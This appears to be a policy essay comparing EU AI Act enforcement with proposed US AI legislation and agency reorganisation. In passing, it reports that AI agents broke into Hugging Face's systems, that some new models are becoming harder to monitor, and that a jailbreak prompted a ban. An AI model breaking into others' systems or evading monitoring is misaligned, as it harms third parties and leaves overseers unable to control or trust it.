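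The AI Board sits between the Commission and the member states and has one representative from each state. Its members share experience and give advice, but the Board cannot fine a company or overrule a national authority, so it resembles a Washington interagency council. Until now, the chair has come from the country holding the EU's presidency, which rotates every six months. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Board's November meeting endorsed rules for an elected chair who serves two years. The longer term would give the chair more time to follow up on what the Board agrees.

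### Sixteen countries late

EU member states had to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. A Commission official later confirmed that most had missed it, according to Dataconomy's *Germany unprepared as EU AI Act enters enforcement phase* (2025). Hamburg's data-protection authority had started training staff to test complex AI systems, hoping that the law would eventually assign it that task.

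In March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27 EU countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. By 9 November, 16 countries had still not finished naming their authorities, the Commission confirmed, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authority, and ten others had made only provisional decisions that still needed formal approval. The other 11 countries had finished, either on time or late. The March and November counts measure slightly different things, so they show improvement but not its exact size.

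B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that people in Denmark had no national route for complaints under the new rules because the government had not named a supervisor. Denmark is not among the six countries on the November list, so it has probably chosen one since, at least provisionally.

Governments may be slow partly because they have to settle rivalries at home. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that the draft plans usually had one central body approve certifiers but divided market surveillance among many. Ireland, for example, divided the work among 15 existing bodies, much as Britain does, while Spain set up a new AI agency. Each country is having its own debate over whether to build on its existing regulators.

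The Commission cannot appoint an Austrian authority itself, but it can open an infringement procedure, which starts with a formal letter and can end with the Court of Justice fining the country. Agence Europe reports that the Commission sent such letters in May 2024 to 18 states that had not named a body to carry out the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing that had taken effect about eight months earlier. Fifteen months after the AI Act deadline, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, was still asking the Commission to start procedures.

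Missing the date has so far had few consequences for the states and may even have helped some of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, lists the slow creation of national authorities and late technical standards among its reasons for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

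### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, shifted some enforcement from member states to the AI Office. The office is now solely responsible for a system if the same corporate group made both the system and its underlying model, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the chatbot. The office also took over responsibility for systems inside very large platforms and search engines.

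The exceptions leave some sensitive fields to the member states, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. The AI Office's authority also covers only the company that makes the system and firms in the same group. If an unrelated business uses the system, a national authority supervises that business.

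The AI Office gained strong powers over the systems in its charge. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal offices. If a company obstructs them, the national authority must help, and may ask for police assistance where appropriate. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. A company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, or an average of €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for each day it refused to comply.

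National authorities lost some control but still have a role in enforcement. The AI Office must warn them before it inspects a company on their territory or takes a system off their market. They can also ask the office to investigate a system they suspect. The office must reply within four months with either a plan to act or its reasons for not acting.

The law promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". This caveat resembles the appropriations clause in American executive orders. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

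### The first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. No British or American agency has a comparable standing power over these developers.

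The Commission also lets others bring it evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office and can alert it to dangerous models. These arrangements partly make up for the small staff, since engineers inside a company may quickly learn what an inspector would need months to find.

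So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported incidents of its own. The Commission asked both companies for information and by late November had sent a second round of questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk mentions no fine or restriction on a model.

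Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders in an open letter to ensure full enforcement. They want the Commission's questions to be followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check those claims.

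Less than four months of enforcement is too short a record to call the Commission timid. It has to establish the facts before it can defend a fine in court. The companies may also argue that the AI Act did not cover what their agents were doing at the time, because it does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some of the worst incidents happened during tests. The Commission could answer that an attack on a real company's servers goes beyond testing.

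### One recruitment tool in two systems

Suppose a Spanish company sells software that ranks job applications and is built on an American developer's general-purpose model. Supermarket chains in Britain and Austria use it. The software ranks applicants lower for gaps in employment, so people who have been seriously ill end up near the bottom of the list, and managers interview only those at the top.

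The table shows who could act in Britain now and in the EU once the high-risk rules apply.

| Step | Britain | EU from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Get the tool's records | ICO, as far as they concern personal data | Spain's market surveillance authority |
| Examine the model underneath | AISI, if the developer agrees | AI Office |
| Stop sales of the tool | Nobody directly | Spain's authority first, then the others |
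| Act against the supermarket | ICO, EHRC or an employment tribunal | Austria's authorities and courts |
| Make the developer change the model | Nobody with a specific power over AI models | Commission, if the developer broke the model rules or the model poses a systemic risk |

In Britain, the applicant's first difficulty is finding out that software was involved. She can ask the supermarket for her personal data and complain to the ICO if the answer is poor. The ICO can audit the company, fine it, and order it to stop processing applicants' data, which would shut the tool down there. In 2024 the ICO published audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools, with almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools had guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names.

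But the ICO's powers depend on a breach of data law, and the applicant's main complaint is discrimination. She can take that complaint to an employment tribunal, perhaps with the EHRC's help, or the EHRC can investigate the supermarket. A ruling against one supermarket would not stop others from using the tool. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, warned that no regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment, so nobody was clearly responsible for applying the five principles there.

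An Austrian applicant who complained today would be in much the same position. Data-protection and discrimination law apply, and the AI Act already bans a few practices, such as reading job applicants' emotions. The Act's main duties for recruitment tools do not start until December 2027. The Spanish company will then have to test the tool, manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it, and the supermarket will have to tell applicants that it uses the tool.

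If the tool still marks down ill people after that date, Spain's authority can demand the tool's documentation and order the company to fix or withdraw it. The authority then notifies the other countries. If neither they nor the Commission objects within three months, those countries must restrict the tool too. If there is an objection, the Commission decides. The Austrian equality body can request the documentation through Austria's market surveillance authority, if the country has named one by then.

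The fault may lie in the American model. If the Spanish authority cannot get the information it needs from the developer, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The Commission may still find that the developer broke no rule, because most duties on ordinary models concern documentation and copyright, and a tendency to mark down career gaps might not count as a large-scale risk. The Spanish company would then have to correct the bias in its own product or choose another model.

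Now suppose the American developer itself sells the recruitment tool. Recruitment is not among the exceptions in the Omnibus, so the AI Office becomes responsible for the developer, while Austria's authority still supervises the supermarket. An Austrian official who suspects a problem with the tool must send a request through the country's single point of contact and may wait four months to hear whether the AI Office will act. In that time, a tool that ranks 10,000 applications a month would rank another 40,000. In Britain the change of seller would make almost no difference, because the ICO and the EHRC would have the same powers.

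The date a tool goes on the market could matter more than who sells it or who regulates it. The high-risk duties cover a tool that a company put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that starts selling in November 2027 therefore has a reason not to fix a flawed tool. Makers of such tools tend to switch to newer models every few months, and an authority will have to decide whether replacing the model in an existing product counts as a significant change.

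## The case for and against a single AI safety agency

A job applicant in Austria who thinks software ranked her unfairly may need help from authorities in Vienna, Madrid and Brussels. One agency with all their powers would at least let her take her complaint to one place. A British parliamentary committee wants a single AI regulator, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to create one in the United States, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

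According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and the department could order a dangerous system to be modified or disconnected from the internet. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and that both versions are in committee.

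The case for such an agency depends on four claims:

1. Divided authority causes serious failures.
2. Putting the authority in one body removes them.
3. The merged body keeps the expertise and independence it needs.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of reorganising.

People who accept the first claim often assume the other three. The United States has reorganised agencies for similar reasons, and the results give some evidence on each claim.

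### What Congress withheld from the intelligence director

Divided authority can contribute to a catastrophe. By March 2000 the CIA knew that Nawaf al-Hazmi, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles, and that his companion Khalid al-Mihdhar held an American visa. The CIA did not put the two men on a watchlist until August 2001. The FBI was still looking for them on 11 September, when they helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody had been in charge of the case as a whole.

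Nothing comparable has happened with AI. As of 2026, the problems of divided authority that outsiders can document are mostly delay, secrecy and contradictory treatment of one company, and the president's dislike of rules explains some of these. For AI, the claim that division causes serious failures is therefore plausible but largely a forecast.

The Commission recommended a national intelligence director with real control over budgets. Congress created the post in December 2004 but withheld much of that control. About four-fifths of intelligence spending went to agencies inside the Defense Department, such as the NSA, and the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee held up the bill to protect the Pentagon's authority over them. The law let the director draw up the national intelligence budget, but without a department head's consent, he could move less than $150 million a year out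 of a department and less than 5 percent of any agency's budget. For an agency with a $10 billion budget, $150 million is 1.5 percent.

The National Counterterrorism Center, which reports to the director of national intelligence, was created to combine warnings about terrorists with other information. It failed to do so in 2009, when a man boarded a flight to Detroit on 25 December with explosives in his underwear, weeks after his father had warned an American embassy about him. The director, Dennis Blair, had also just lost a dispute with the CIA over who would choose the top American intelligence official in each foreign country. He resigned in May 2010, the third director in about five years. His successor, James Clapper, served for more than six years. Clapper had previously run intelligence at the Pentagon, and his connections there probably helped him more than his legal authority as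 director did.

This is better evidence of what Congress will agree to than of whether merging works, because Congress left the agencies where they were. A single AI agency would want the NSA's hackers and the Energy Department's weapons scientists, and the armed services committees oversee both. Jay Clayton, who now holds the intelligence director's post, has run into the same limits while chairing the Super Intelligence Force.

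In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), the law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell questioned whether full unification was desirable. A unified body coordinates more easily, but separate bodies offer competing analyses and, as Landau argued, another chance to catch an error. The better design depends on which failure is more likely. Unification should help if CAISI finds a danger but the officials with the power to act on it never hear of it, while a separate NSA test could catch a danger that CAISI's test misses.

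### One commission with two aims

The Atomic Energy Commission held the kind of combined authority that advocates of a single AI agency want. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. An official who demanded an expensive safety feature therefore burdened the industry that his colleagues were trying to build.

The conflict became public over emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if it loses its normal supply. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water failed to reach the simulated core. In 1972 the commission began long hearings on its cooling rules, where engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the evidence behind those rules. More experiments would have helped, but the division that developed new reactors controlled the safety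 research budget and gave priority to a new type of reactor.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Its promotional work went to a body that soon became part of the Energy Department. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and had its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask the officials promoting nuclear power to pay for their experiments.

The split did not produce a good regulator straight away. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator, and that its staff concentrated on licensing new plants rather than overseeing those already running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules considerably after that.

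A regulator whose only aim is safety can also become too cautious, because people blame it for accidents and rarely thank it for cheap electricity. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Excessive caution is a reasonable complaint about a mature regulator, but a poor reason to give a new AI agency a second aim, such as keeping America ahead of China.

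### What it cost to merge 22 agencies

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 moved 22 agencies and about 170,000 employees into one department. The merger brought customs, immigration and agriculture inspectors, who had worked at the same airports for different departments, into a single border service. But it left out the FBI and the CIA, whose failure to share information was a major reason for the reform.

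Some expertise suffered in the move. When GAO surveyed the agriculture specialists who had transferred, most of the experienced ones reported doing fewer inspections than before. By the time Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had lost many senior staff, and another part of the department had taken over its preparedness grants. Weak levees and slow local decisions also contributed to that disaster. Still, Congress thought the reorganisation damaging enough that in 2006 it returned preparedness to the agency and restricted the secretary's power to remove it again.

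GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk government activities in 2003 and warned that such a transformation could take five to seven years. The department first received a clean audit opinion on all its accounts for 2013. Twenty years after the merger, GAO still considered parts of its management high-risk.

Congress did not merge its own committees when it created the Department of Homeland Security. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that the department's leaders had to appear before, and later counts passed 100. O'Connell saw the same pattern in intelligence, where Congress reorganised the agencies much more readily than its own oversight. A single committee would not fully solve the problem either. One joint committee oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, and it was among nuclear power's strongest supporters.

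An AI safety agency would be far smaller than Homeland Security, so the merger should be less disruptive, but a slow transition is riskier when the technology changes so quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that government testing prevents 20 units of harm a year and that a completed merger would prevent another 5 a year. If staff are 30 percent less effective during a five-year transition, the government prevents 6 fewer units a year, or 30 in all, and the new agency needs six more years to make up the difference. If the transition takes one year, the agency needs only a little over a year.

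The Sanders-Casar bills would avoid much of this problem by pausing advanced AI development. The pause would last until the new regulator was running and had set its rules, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. American models could not become more dangerous while the regulator was being set up, though foreign ones could. But politicians could use staffing to control how long the pause lasted. Senators who liked it could prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary, and a president who disliked it could declare the department ready too early.

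### The risk of fixing the wrong design in place

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of international bodies to set out the trade-offs of centralisation. Some of these apply less within one country. An international organisation with strict rules may attract few members because states can refuse to join, whereas an agency cannot lawfully opt out of a statute. In 2004, however, the Pentagon came fairly close to opting out by getting its exemptions written into the law.

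Centralisation gives an agency more power and reduces duplicated effort, including competition for the same few machine-learning specialists. But that power can deter other bodies from making useful rules. Cihon and colleagues give the example of environmental treaty negotiators, who avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the powerful World Trade Organization. A strong AI agency could similarly lead a bank supervisor to drop a useful rule on lending software to avoid a dispute.

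The main risks of a central body are slowness and brittleness. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failures affect every subject it handles. Cihon and colleagues conclude that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation.

A single agency would also have only one relationship with each company. If the same officials had handled Anthropic's military contracts and the testing of its models for nuclear risks, the company's dispute with the Pentagon could easily have ended both.

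Cihon and colleagues recommend, for now, checking whether existing bodies contradict one another, help one another, and fill gaps without central direction. The American record on the first two is mixed, since departments contradicted one another over Anthropic but work together in CAISI's joint testing group. The record on filling gaps is poor because no agency has a duty to test new models for biological risk before release. Congress could assign that duty without merging any agencies.

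### A law for CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would write CAISI into law without moving any agency, is the smallest change under discussion. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the center's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. It would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the usual pay rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's.

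The bill gives the center no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement power. It also bars any government in the United States from using information a developer gives the center to regulate that developer's related activity. Under this clause, if Anthropic had reported the Fable jailbreak to CAISI, Commerce probably could not have based a ban on that report. The purpose is sensible, because companies will volunteer more if they know the information cannot be used against them, but the clause would write part of the gap between expertise and authority into law.

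Publication would remain optional, so a White House adviser could still ask the center to hold back a report, and the director could lawfully agree. This section of the bill would expire after five years. The bill would also give the center two aims similar to those of the Atomic Energy Commission, measuring the risks of AI and supporting American leadership in the technology.

Funding is another weakness. The bill authorises $20 million a year, but its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, has said the center probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop also reports that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised that sum for three years. Under that draft, CAISI would also have certified the auditors of AI companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A Senate bill described in the Office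 of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) focuses on voluntary standards and on test facilities shared with the national laboratories.

A law for CAISI would be easy to carry out because no staff would have to change agencies, and the case for it doesn't rely on the claim that merging agencies removes failures. But the law would work only if officials with power listened to better-funded testers, and the Fable ban suggests they may not.

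### One agency with the last word

Congress could instead leave the experts in their own agencies and let one department decide when they disagree. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes close to this for emergencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a frontier model after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

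No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the department would have tie-breaking power. Its orders could also cover models that a company was still developing or using internally, and could address biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking. But this exclusive authority would be narrow. The Pentagon could presumably still call a company a supply-chain risk, because that judgement does not rest on an imminent catastrophe.

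Other proposals give final authority to different bodies. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced in November, under which Commerce would write the rules and the NSA would review models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a planned AI Kill Switch Act that would let the homeland security secretary order shutdowns. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, only Commerce could ask federal judges in Washington to halt a model, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

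| Proposal | Who examines models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New AI department | Refusal of authorisation, or an order from the department |
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI, if the developer agrees | No power |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers that Commerce licenses | Emergency order from the commerce secretary |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Developers must generally follow the NSA's recommendations |
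| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing body described | Order from the homeland security secretary after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Hawley's 2025 bill | Energy Department | Fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators under Commerce | Court order that Commerce requests |

If Congress passed two or three of these bills, it could create new overlaps while trying to remove old ones. For example, the FRONTIER Act would give Commerce exclusive power, which would conflict with a shutdown power for Homeland Security unless the later law resolved the overlap.

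The proposals also differ in how they handle delay. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company could release it if the government missed the deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can act first but must then justify the order at a hearing for the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to agree before anything stopped. This protects companies better from a vindictive official but would be slow if a system were already spreading. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

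A lead agency avoids the drawbacks of merging agencies and lets experts stay where they are. But its head must understand what they say, and the FRONTIER Act does little to ensure this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary who would run the scheme. That official would have 180 days to write several major rules, with no authorised budget and no special hiring power. The bill does not mention CAISI, to which the Great American AI Act had given most of these duties. Commerce would therefore have a new office with authority and an existing one, CAISI, with expertise, and the Commerce secretary would have to make them work together.

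### Auditors and published rules

Some proposals would keep the current division of powers but make mistakes easier for outsiders to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for having the NSA's director help set the test for frontier models and then decide which models meet it. It recommends that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

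These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for income. Their funding comes from the government, however, and the NSA belongs to the department that would choose them. An assessor in that position may be good at finding technical errors but less willing to say that its sponsor has favoured one company. An extra check would also take up part of the 30-day window.

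The Federation of American Scientists also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, publish criteria for the trusted partners that receive models early. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to exclude a firm because of a political quarrel.

De Mooy would have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and what the outcome was. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. That would put pressure on the reviewers without revealing any test questions.

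A coalition letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups goes further on regulating companies, calling for mandatory independent audits and binding, government-written safety standards. It doesn't specify which agency would write the standards. The FRONTIER Act includes a version of the audits. It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary. GAO would report each year on whether these verifiers were independent of the industry.

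The case for audit and disclosure duties does not depend on whether divided authority causes serious failures. A published reason for the Fable ban would have been useful whether one agency or five had made the decision. But disclosure alone cannot stop a dangerous model, so someone still needs the power to act on what an auditor finds.

### The committees again

Any of these laws has to get through a Congress that divides AI among several committees. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The American AI Security Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence, and the House bill for a new AI department went to Oversight. The three bills involve four committees, each with a reason to prefer an agency it already oversees.

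The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

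President Trump could also veto a mandatory scheme. If every member voted, the Democrats, with 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. That many Republicans are more likely to support audit duties and money for CAISI than a new department.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wants Congress to quickly set up a bipartisan commission to work out what government's role should be, and to immediately require some safeguards, such as independent reviewers inside AI companies. She cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. Congress acted on its advice about intelligence within five months, but the commission had taken 20 months to report, and the Pentagon's allies rewrote the part about budgets.
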